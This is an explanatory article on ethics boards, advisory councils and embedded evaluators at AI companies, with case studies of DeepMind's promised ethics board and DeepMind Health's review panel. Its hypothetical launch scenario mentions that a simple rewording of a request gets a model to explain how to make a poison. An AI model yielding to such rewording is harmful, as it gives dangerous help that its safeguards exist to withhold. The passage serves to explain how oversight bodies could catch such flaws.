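# Ethics boards, advisory councils and external oversight bodies at AI companies

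## The kinds of oversight body and what to ask of each

For more than a decade, AI companies have set up groups to check the companies' conduct, under names such as ethics board, advisory council, review committee and independent panel. Some consist of professors who meet a few times a year, others of the company's own engineers or directors. Since October 2026, a few have consisted of outside researchers with desks and laptops inside the company. The groups review matters ranging from the release of a new model to the deletion of a single post. In nearly every case, the company set up the group or agreed to it without being legally required to.

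*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition fits the whole field, but it covers both bodies that can stop a launch and bodies that can only comment on one in writing. Telling them apart requires knowing who holds power in an ordinary company.

### Where power sits in a company

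Shareholders own the company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and other senior officers to run the business from day to day. Descriptions of this arrangement usually start from the law of Delaware, which *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, calls a leading jurisdiction of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and the holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove a director with or without cause. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, an official summary, the board sets long-term plans and hires and fires executives, and only some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. Directors owe the company duties of loyalty and care. They also have a duty of oversight, which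 requires them to try in good faith to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them.

Executives normally decide whether to launch a product, and they answer to directors, who answer to shareholders. A new oversight body has to fit somewhere in this chain of accountability.

Executives can create an oversight body beneath themselves by an internal order, and abolish it the same way. The board can hand part of its own authority to a committee. Such a committee may use nearly all the board's powers, though it cannot, for example, change the bylaws. The Delaware Code allows only directors to sit on it, so an outside expert must become a director to hold that kind of power. The company can also set up an oversight body by signing a contract with outsiders. Finally, the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can assign some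 of the board's powers to other people. Schuett and colleagues add that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to an ethics board.

### Five kinds of body

Most of the groups that AI companies have set up fall into one of these kinds:

- An advisory board (or council, or panel) is a group of outsiders whom the company chooses and whose opinions it may ignore. Google's external council of 2019 is an example.
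- An internal review council is a group of the company's own staff or executives that reviews products, research or releases, such as Microsoft's Aether committee.
- A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board delegates a task, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
- An adjudicating body is an outside body whose rulings on individual cases the company has promised to carry out. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, is the standard case.
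- An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to internal systems, records or staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, took up this role at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October of that year.

An oversight body's name is a poor guide to what kind of body it is. For example, neither Meta's Oversight Board nor Microsoft's Aether committee is a body of company directors.

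Schuett and colleagues argue that employees get information easily but find it much harder than outsiders to play an adversarial role, and have less protection if they do. Outsiders can speak more freely but take longer to learn how the company works. Embedded assessment is an attempt to avoid this tradeoff by placing people who work for someone else inside the company. How well it succeeds depends on the terms, which have differed a good deal between companies.

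### The four questions

Four questions help distinguish strong oversight bodies from weak ones. Who chooses, pays and removes the members? What may the body decide? What may it see and publish? Who can dissolve it? Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives Anthropic's own list of what outside evaluators need: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. That list overlaps with the first and third questions but doesn't cover what a body may decide or who can dissolve it.

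The first appointments to an oversight body matter most, because a bad choice can make the whole body fail. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee will often be the best way to make them. They would then prefer the body to fill its own vacancies, since a company that keeps appointing members can steer the body over time. If the company can dismiss members for unwelcome opinions, they have a reason to keep those opinions quiet, so the usual safeguard is to allow removal only for misconduct. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), trustees may remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they ruled.

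A company that pays the members of an oversight body directly gains leverage over them, but unpaid members can rarely spare much time. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta instead pays several years' money in advance into a trust that funds the Oversight Board. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group.

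An outside body starts with public information and what the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues note that the company may, intentionally or not, withhold material, overemphasise the favourable parts, send it late or bury it in long documents. A right to request particular records is more useful than a promise of briefings, and access to staff matters too. When OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI could approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they spoke to.

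Companies and evaluators have recently fought hardest over publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from Reuters, cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Ten days later it announced terms under which it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. A more modest right is to tell readers what the evaluator could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Without it, readers cannot tell whether an evaluator found no problems or was prevented from looking for them.

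Senior managers or directors can dissolve an internal council whenever they like, and a board that created a committee by resolution can pass another to withdraw its powers. An advisory board lasts only as long as the company wants its advice; Google closed its council about a week after announcing it. Meta's Oversight Board is better protected because an irrevocable trust separates it from the company, and changing its charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. The money still comes from Meta. Members can also end a body themselves, as nine of the eleven on Axon's board effectively did by resigning in 2022.

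### From recommendation to binding ruling

What a body may decide is a matter of degree, and four degrees cover most cases.

An oversight body's weakest power is to make recommendations that the company may follow, reject or ignore. The body has more power if the company has a duty to respond. The company can still reject a recommendation, but it has to say so, usually in public and by a deadline, which makes the recommendation harder to ignore. Meta has accepted this duty for the Oversight Board's general policy recommendations.

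A power to delay lets an oversight body hold back a launch or project until the company meets a concern. The body doesn't decide what the company must do in the end, but the product waits if executives do nothing, whereas it would ship if the body could only recommend. Even a few weeks' delay can be expensive when companies are racing to release first, so a company has good reason to take the concern seriously.

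A binding ruling is final, and the company must comply with it. The same body can have binding power over some matters but not others. Meta promises to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, but on policy the Board is entitled only to a response.

Schuett and colleagues note that an outside body cannot physically make a company obey a "binding" decision, and that the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks its contract with the body is liability under that contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override a decision. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, and those powers cover only the matters listed in its charter. A recommendation can carry more weight than its formal status suggests if members are ready to publish it or resign over it, or if employees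 threaten to leave.

### A launch on Friday

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Friday. On Wednesday, a staff tester finds that a simple rewording of a request gets the model to explain how to make a poison, which it should refuse to do. The executives think the fix can wait until after the launch, but the tester disagrees.

An advisory board would probably not hear of it in time. Google's council planned four meetings a year, and Axon's board held two, with informal contact in between. If the chief executive did write to the members on Wednesday night, they could discuss it on Thursday and advise the company to wait. The company could launch anyway, and the members could then object in public or resign.

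An internal review council could know by Wednesday evening, because its members can read the test logs, talk to the tester and run the prompt themselves. They can hold the launch if the company's release procedure requires their approval. But the executives wrote that procedure and can make an exception to it, and the members' careers depend on those executives.

A board committee has the strongest legal authority of these bodies, provided that the board has given it power over releases. It can then order executives to delay one. Under the Delaware Code, its members can act quickly, either by majority vote in a telephone meeting or by unanimous written consent without a meeting. However, directors are often part-time and rely largely on management for information. If nobody sends them a worrying test result, the model may be released before they know there is a reason to delay it.

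An adjudicating body would most likely have no jurisdiction over a model launch. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can order Meta to restore a post but not to postpone a model. Even a body with a mandate over launches could run out of time. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) normally require two days' notice for a remote special meeting of the full membership and eight weeks' notice for one in person, with an exception to the two-day rule for imminent emergencies. Members notified on Wednesday afternoon would meet remotely on Friday afternoon, perhaps after the launch. The board's charter allows faster review of urgent cases, but only if Meta asks for it. A body of this kind would therefore need a rule that delays the launch while it deliberates.

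An embedded assessor might have found the flaw before the tester did. It could reproduce the failure and warn the company the same day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists rights of access and publication for METR. An assessor with only those rights could not hold the launch. Its influence would come from the report it publishes later, and from the executives knowing on Wednesday that the report is coming.

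### Why companies set them up

Few of these bodies could stop the Friday launch, so it may seem odd that companies bother with the weaker ones or ever agree to the stronger ones.

Outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. A body that employees trust can also warn of trouble early. Schuett and colleagues describe a case in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw but the research lead wants to release the system anyway. An ethics board could take the matter to the directors.

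Companies also want the public to believe them. Meta says it created the Oversight Board "because we don't think we should make those decisions alone". Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Pressure from staff also influences oversight, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators after researchers had left the company and voiced fears about the technology, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

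Companies may also hope to avoid regulation. Later that month the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR took the accord as a signal that no government regulation would follow for now. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI then presented its own embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for the worst version of this motive, in which a company uses an ethics body to look responsible or hold off the law without changing its conduct.

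## DeepMind's promised ethics board, 2014 to 2021

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of the deal. Seven years later, neither company had published the board's membership or mandate.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. They thought such software could be dangerous, and Hassabis had always told employees that staying independent was the best protection. Elon Musk shared the worry and, according to *The control key* (2023), invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. But large technology companies were soon bidding heavily for AI researchers, and Hassabis decided he had to sell the company.

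### A condition of the sale

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), describes the negotiations over DeepMind's sale. Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012. The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. The founders sold to Google, which had offered $650 million.

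Two people have supported parts of this account on the record. Hassabis said that the sale depended on Google forming an internal ethics committee, according to Android Authority's *Google to talk AI ethics*. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian for *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

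These descriptions all include a promise by Google, but they differ on what it promised. An internal committee, unlike an independent board, could consist entirely of Google employees. Tallinn expected the board to "oversee and consult", which could mean anything from giving advice to approving projects. Without the text of the promise, an outsider cannot tell which of these Google accepted.

The public learned of the board only through a leak. The companies did not confirm its existence when they announced the purchase, but Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported it the same day for the technology news site The Information. Within two weeks, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. They wondered whether the purchase was connected to Google's recent acquisition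 of seven robotics companies, one of which had contracts with the US military, or whether Google just wanted a better search engine. Publishing the condition on military use would have answered some of these questions.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, according to three people whom Metz and colleagues do not name. Musk no longer had a stake in DeepMind, because Google had bought the whole company. He and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, both attended. About a month earlier, the two had argued at Musk's birthday party over whether AI would destroy humanity.

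If Page or Musk was a member of the board, rather than a host or guest, he had a serious conflict of interest. Page would have been overseeing his own company. Musk was about to help start a competitor. His dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers that summer led to the creation of OpenAI before the end of the year. A published membership list would have let outsiders raise both conflicts.

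In a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, made public through his lawsuit against that company, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its winning would be very bad news. Evidently nothing he heard at SpaceX had reassured him. But the email is weak evidence about the board itself, since Musk by then had a rival laboratory to promote.

### The refusal to name members

In January 2016, The Guardian asked Hassabis at a press conference whether DeepMind would make any information about the board public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He said that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters, that its main purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that it had done nothing major enough to announce. His answer is consistent with later reports that the board first met five months earlier.

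It was also the only on-the-record answer the newspaper got in three years of asking both companies about the board. DeepMind would not name the members, say what they discussed, or confirm that they had officially met. When the newspaper asked whether Hassabis's comment still stood, a spokesperson said that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI and that it took a long time to bring them up to date on the field.

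A 2016 article quoted on the blog pbokelly (2016) described a board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and reported Hassabis as saying that their names would probably come out "shortly". Suleyman seems to have had doubts about Google choosing the members without any oversight. When asked what gave the company the right to do so, he replied that he had said exactly this to Page, according to a paraphrase by Nature World News (2016).

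There is a reasonable case for some of the secrecy. A board that examines unreleased research cannot publish everything it reads, and members who are still learning the subject may ask better questions in private. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defended the companies' silence to The Guardian. He thought doing the job well was more important than doing it quickly, since the board was meant to focus on long-term issues. He also could not think of another small company whose buyer had set up a mechanism to ensure that its inventions were used ethically and safely.

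These arguments justify keeping the discussions private, but it is harder to see why they justify hiding the members' names. Lucid.AI, a Texan startup, had a six-person ethics board whose membership was public, and DeepMind itself named the members of a separate panel for its health projects. Secrecy also weakens the members, because an adviser who resigns in protest puts pressure on a company only if people know the adviser was there. Neither company had committed to publishing any findings, so outsiders could not have told whether the board had discovered a serious problem or had stopped meeting.

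### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, reported that the board had far more power than these public statements suggested. According to the investigation, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London had drafted it. The contract gave the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create, so that Google could not take over that technology on its own.

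Hodson attributes the contract to one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, who also said that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous technology. A second unnamed source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days", which neither confirms nor rules out the contract Hodson describes. The report is specific enough to take seriously, but its sourcing is weak for such a large claim.

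If this account is accurate, the contract would have given the board more formal power than most ethics bodies have had, because the board could have controlled the technology and not just commented on it. It is less clear whether this would have given the public much protection.

The founders' seats are one reason for doubt. A board that included Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman might have restrained Google, but it would have been poorly placed to restrain DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. They may have been sincere, and even right, but independent oversight exists partly to check people who believe this about themselves.

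The contract also applied to AGI, a technology that did not exist. DeepMind's work in those years included programs that played board games and software that cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres. As systems improved, someone would have had to decide when the contract took effect. The board could have claimed control early if the decision was its own, while Google could have kept saying that its latest system did not yet qualify. Experts disagree about what counts as AGI, so the timing would have depended largely on a definition that the public has never seen.

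The agreement would also have been difficult to enforce. If DeepMind built a system that the board considered to be AGI, and Google's executives wanted to put it into a product over the board's objections, DeepMind could sue Google for breach of contract. But Google, as DeepMind's only shareholder, could normally replace the directors who brought the case. The new directors could drop it, or the two companies could agree to amend the contract. The board's members could sue only if the contract gave them that right. Employees, scientists and the public would have no standing under a private agreement that they could not read. The reporting on DeepMind describes no outside party like the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board.

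Hodson argues that Hassabis had other kinds of leverage. Many researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, and some might have left if Google had pushed him aside. DeepMind's scientific successes also brought Google good publicity, and Page was sympathetic to its goals. This leverage had limits. In November 2018, DeepMind's health division became part of the new Google Health, and the hospitals it worked with got three days' notice. DeepMind said everyone had agreed the change made sense, but the division's employees were angry, and Hodson takes the episode as evidence that peripheral parts of DeepMind were vulnerable.

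### The talks on independence

The founders spent years seeking a firmer arrangement than the one made in 2014. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone Alphabet unit. People familiar with the effort have since said that senior executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed him, arguing that AI was too important strategically and that DeepMind had no customer except Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, according to people who knew of the event, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to break away.

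In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had called off the talks about DeepMind's autonomy (excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021). Her unnamed sources said that Hassabis had told staff about the decision on a video call in April. DeepMind's founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes the same report, adds that DeepMind's leaders had also suggested a partial spinout.

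Google objected on financial grounds, and the objection had some merit. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and had covered its losses since, including £477 million in 2019. A nonprofit structure might have left Google paying for research that it could no longer direct or sell. The founders knew when they sold the company in 2014 that Google would eventually expect a return. They accepted its money and computing power while hoping to keep control of the results, but as the research became more valuable, Google had less reason to let them keep it.

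The length of these talks is also relevant to the 2019 report about the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind already had a secure legal right to keep its AGI technology out of Google's sole control, its leaders had less need to spend years negotiating for a new structure. The agreement may have been weaker than the unnamed source believed. Alternatively, the founders may have trusted it but wanted protection for the powerful systems that would come before AGI, or they may have doubted that they could enforce it against their own parent company. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

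DeepMind told The Verge on the record that it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and was proud to have both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support (*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*). This supports the claim that the companies discussed DeepMind's structure, but it does not show what DeepMind asked for or why the talks ended.

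On the April call, Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Olson identified this body as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly the company's highest review board. The council was part of the company whose control had worried DeepMind's founders.

The Journal's report did not mention what happened to the board that Google promised in 2014. Google had never published a charter for it or named its members, so the company could let it lapse without an announcement.

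From then on, the founders' influence depended mainly on the jobs they held. Hassabis gained much more in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge. In August 2026 he left that position to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared his departure would break down the firewall between DeepMind and Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

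## DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel, 2016 to 2018

In February 2016, a month after Hassabis declined to give details of DeepMind's ethics board, the company launched a health division and announced that a panel of outsiders would review its work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Unlike the board Google had promised in 2014, this panel published two long reports. They show what its members could examine, what they asked for and how the company responded.

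### Streams and the hospital records

DeepMind Health's first product was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses meant to speed up treatment of acute kidney injury. The condition can be fatal and has few or no symptoms in its early stages, but a blood test can reveal it through a rise in creatinine, a waste product of muscles. NHS England already had a standard algorithm for detecting that rise. Streams, which did not use machine learning, sent the resulting alerts to a clinician's phone, along with the patient's earlier results.

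Clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a large hospital group, approached DeepMind in July 2015. That October and November, the trust transferred five years of identifiable information on 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test the app, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The public did not learn the scale of the transfer until New Scientist reported it in April 2016.

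*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) sets out the critics' case most fully. Julia Powles is a legal scholar, and Hal Hodson is the journalist who later reported on the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under British rules, a hospital can share patients' identifiable records without asking them if the sharing supports their own treatment, or "direct care". Powles and Hodson accepted that this covered patients being monitored for kidney injury. But the transfer also included people who had never had the blood test for it, and some who had since left the hospital or died. The contract allowed DeepMind to build tools for almost any illness and did not specifically forbid linking the records with Google's other data. Neither party had consulted the data protection or health research regulators before the transfer.

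DeepMind's clinicians replied with a letter listing 37 alleged errors, which the journal's editor reprinted in full (Kun 2018, *Editorial DeepMind*). The clinicians argued that a hospital cannot know in advance whose kidneys will fail, and that a doctor treating the condition needs the patient's history, so any electronic records system has to store data on everyone. They also pointed to a clause that limited DeepMind to acting on the Royal Free's instructions. Powles and Hodson (2018) answered that DeepMind and the Royal Free had both rebuffed their attempts to verify access to the data through an audit.

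The clinicians' argument is good for an app that doctors are using on the wards, but weaker for November 2015 to January 2017, when the hospital had not yet deployed Streams for patient care, according to Powles and Hodson.

On 3 July 2017 the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, concluded that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* reported her findings that the trust had not adequately told patients about the testing and that they would not have expected it. She imposed no fines but asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an outside audit.

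Denham's finding applied only to the trust. The law at the time made only the "data controller" liable for a breach, meaning the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. Denham treated DeepMind as a "data processor", which handles data on a controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind had enough discretion to count as a joint controller, and they objected that Denham had accepted the company's description of itself without offering evidence.

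### The panel's terms

Mustafa Suleyman, who led the health work, personally chose the nine members. He wrote that he wanted people who "could be angry and critical", and none of the nine had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet; Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor; Mike Bracken, a former digital chief for the UK government; and several senior figures from medicine. The panel first met in June 2016 and elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as chair.

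The panel's members were unpaid. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and they could hire anyone without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They set their own agenda and only had to publish an annual report. They also read DeepMind's unredacted contracts with the Royal Free.

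The panel had strong information rights for an advisory body, and its members knew of no other company that had set up a panel on similar terms. But neither of its reports describes any power to delay a product or compel a change.

Powles and Hodson thought the panel's members were unlikely to disagree fundamentally with DeepMind, because the company had picked them and they gained prestige from the association. By the end of January 2017 the panel had published no minutes, and no member had publicly criticised the hospital deal. They thought the panel could at best supplement outside regulators by getting at internal data, and at worst might crowd out more independent critics. DeepMind's clinicians gave this last concern some support in May 2017, when their reply to the paper cited the panel as evidence of the company's openness, although the panel had not yet published anything.

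Others were more favourable. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised the panel's budget and its freedom from secrecy agreements, but suggested that future members be chosen through an open application process.

### What the members found in 2017

The panel's first report came out on 5 July 2017, two days after the Commissioner's finding. The panel considered the use of the Royal Free's data its most important question and commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. DeepMind gave the firm unredacted documents and offered to answer any questions.

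Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor. He found no evidence that it had violated its contracts or breached confidence, though he thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data. The panel took his findings to mean that any breach of data protection law was a matter for the Royal Free, and said it would not comment further. Its stated concern about the original agreement was a lack of clarity, which a new agreement in November 2016 had corrected.

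This was a narrow response from a panel that wanted to hold DeepMind to higher standards than other companies. The legal opinion addressed who was liable, not whether DeepMind should have accepted so many identifiable records without patients' knowledge. The members could have commented on that even if the hospital bore the legal blame. Outsiders could not check Wainman's reasoning, because the published appendices included the security and clinical reviews but not his opinion.

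The members had some reason for restraint, because the Commissioner's investigation was still open when they wrote and they had no role in reviewing the hospital. They promised to return to the subject. A year later, they noted that the Commissioner's conclusion agreed with their lawyer's, and they urged DeepMind and the hospital to avoid similar concerns in future. DeepMind had already criticised itself more harshly. In the week of the Commissioner's finding, Suleyman and Dominic King, the clinical lead, wrote "We got that wrong" about their focus on tools for doctors and nurses and their neglect of accountability to patients and the public.

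The panel's own budget was more useful on security. Its members said they lacked the expertise to test DeepMind's systems, so they used the budget to hire First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the work and visited the data centre. The analysts examined the app, the connections between DeepMind's systems and other software, the servers, and the way DeepMind developed its code. They found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. One of the low-severity vulnerabilities was that the app kept clinicians logged in without regularly asking for a password, which saved time in an emergency but could help a sophisticated attacker. The review covered only systems entirely within DeepMind's control, so it did not establish whether the hospital's own computers were secure.

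The panel also hired specialists to study how people would use Streams. They found that clinicians could not operate the screen in surgical gloves and recommended a better way to manage large numbers of alerts, since tired staff may start ignoring them. The panel's members worried that doctors elsewhere would see the app as "parachuted in" from outside. The Royal Free had a dedicated team to answer its kidney alerts, which most ordinary hospitals would not have.

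### How DeepMind responded

When the panel's first annual report was published, DeepMind promised several changes and announced that Paul Buchanan, a patient advocate, would lead its work with patients and the public. The second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) included DeepMind's written replies to the first report's recommendations.

| What the panel recommended in 2017 | What DeepMind had done by June 2018 |
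|---|---|
| Adopt a firm policy of publishing all future public-sector contracts | Published its contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil, and said it continued to suggest publication to its partners |
| Deal with the security vulnerabilities | Limited repeated login requests; other fixes were still on its list |
| Consult medical royal colleges and other experts early | Met several colleges and set up advisory groups |
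| Urgently develop a strategy for public engagement | Held patient events and a day-long summit, but had no cohesive plan for following up its priorities |
| Consider how Streams might affect performance management, litigation and staffing | Replied that it had not designed Streams for managing performance or planning staffing, and that hospitals could use its logs in legal cases |
| Consider infection risks | Said that this was a matter for hospitals, and alerted their infection control teams |

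DeepMind acted most readily on the app's design. It added a warning for lost signal, began work on an Android version and replaced an ambiguous yes-or-no button, "Will you see this person", with three clearer options. Its reply on performance management was less satisfactory. The panel had asked what hospitals might do with records of how quickly each doctor answered an alert, and DeepMind described what it had intended the app to do.

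The panel treated DeepMind's promises to fix minor security flaws as if the work were complete. It wrote that DeepMind had "now dealt with these issues" and saw no need for another audit that year, but DeepMind's own reply described some of the fixes as planned and said that one was waiting on changes to outside software.

The audit that the Commissioner had required also appeared that month. In it, the law firm Linklaters considered the Royal Free's current use of Streams lawful, but this did not settle whether the 2015 transfer had been. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) listed three recommendations that concerned DeepMind. One was to add a duty for DeepMind to tell the hospital if the hospital's instructions appeared to break data protection law, and King said that DeepMind was working on the change. The Commissioner could require the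 Royal Free to commission this audit, whereas the panel had to rely on DeepMind's willingness to cooperate.

### The warning about Alphabet

In its second year, the panel wrote twelve principles for health technology companies, including protecting privacy, publishing evidence, making only a reasonable profit and promoting competition. DeepMind agreed that the panel could judge it against these principles every year.

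The panel's members were concerned that DeepMind Health could gain excessive monopoly power. A hospital that builds its routines around one supplier's software may find it hard to leave, even when a competitor offers something better or cheaper. The members did not accuse DeepMind of trapping hospitals, and they were encouraged by its use of FHIR, an open standard that lets different suppliers' systems exchange health records, and by its plan to build many of Streams's features as modules that hospitals could easily swap.

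Powles and Hodson had raised a related concern in 2017, that early access to NHS data would give DeepMind a lead smaller companies could not close. The panel's report contains a partial answer. Moorfields Eye Hospital, which had supplied eye scans for a DeepMind research project, kept control of the cleaned-up dataset and could offer it to others. But Powles and Hodson had also noted that DeepMind would keep the algorithms it trained on such data, so competitors would still have to repeat that work.

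The panel's most important questions were whether Alphabet, DeepMind Health's owner, could later order the unit to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could abandon the unit's commitments. Law and contracts would still apply, but many of the measures that interested the panel went beyond what the law required. The panel urged DeepMind Health to strengthen its separation from Alphabet and to look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. It also asked for a clearer account of a promise on the unit's website that data would never be "connected to Google accounts or services", because a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud service. The members considered the service secure but thought some people would see using it as a broken promise.

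In DeepMind's reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) did not mention Alphabet or Google. He said that the company was developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He promised more varied user testing, better public engagement and clarity about which legal agreements bound DeepMind in its work with hospitals. He also repeated that DeepMind could use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. This was useful information about the contracts, but the panel had asked about commitments outside them.

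The panel's own terms changed in the same year. Its members had said in 2017 that unpaid work was unsustainable because those whose employers would not donate their time could not do enough of it. They preferred an honorarium, along with fixed terms and a more independent method of appointment. Under the new terms, each member received £6,157 a year in return for attending at least three of the four annual meetings. Appointments were still not very independent, because the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members but DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, would make the final decision. The members also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything about their work outside the annual report.

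The notice period gave the company a chance to correct errors but not a veto. Still, DeepMind was now paying the members as well as choosing them, and they had given up some freedom over when to publish.

### The move to Google

DeepMind announced the health unit's move to Google on 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's warning about Alphabet. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close as a result. Three new members had been appointed that year to replace Bracken, Horton and Martin Bromiley.

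DeepMind said the move would help it expand Streams, and the panel's criticism may have had nothing to do with it. But the move showed that the panel had little protection. DeepMind Health appointed the members, provided their budget and gave them access, and neither report describes any arrangement that would have kept the panel in place under another part of Alphabet. A contract with the hospitals might have given the hospitals the right to insist that the panel continue.

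In April 2019, the month Google closed its external advisory council, The Wall Street Journal reported disagreements involving the panel. People familiar with the matter said these concerned the members' access to information, whether their recommendations should bind DeepMind, and how independent the unit could remain from Google. The dispute over independence is consistent with the panel's public warnings. The complaint about access is harder to reconcile with the panel's first report, in which Huppert described "almost unfettered access", although the members may have wanted to see more as they began asking about Alphabet's plans.

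In *Prismall v Google*, Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024 because the facts common to the whole group were not enough to give every member a viable claim.

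## Google's external advisory council of 2019

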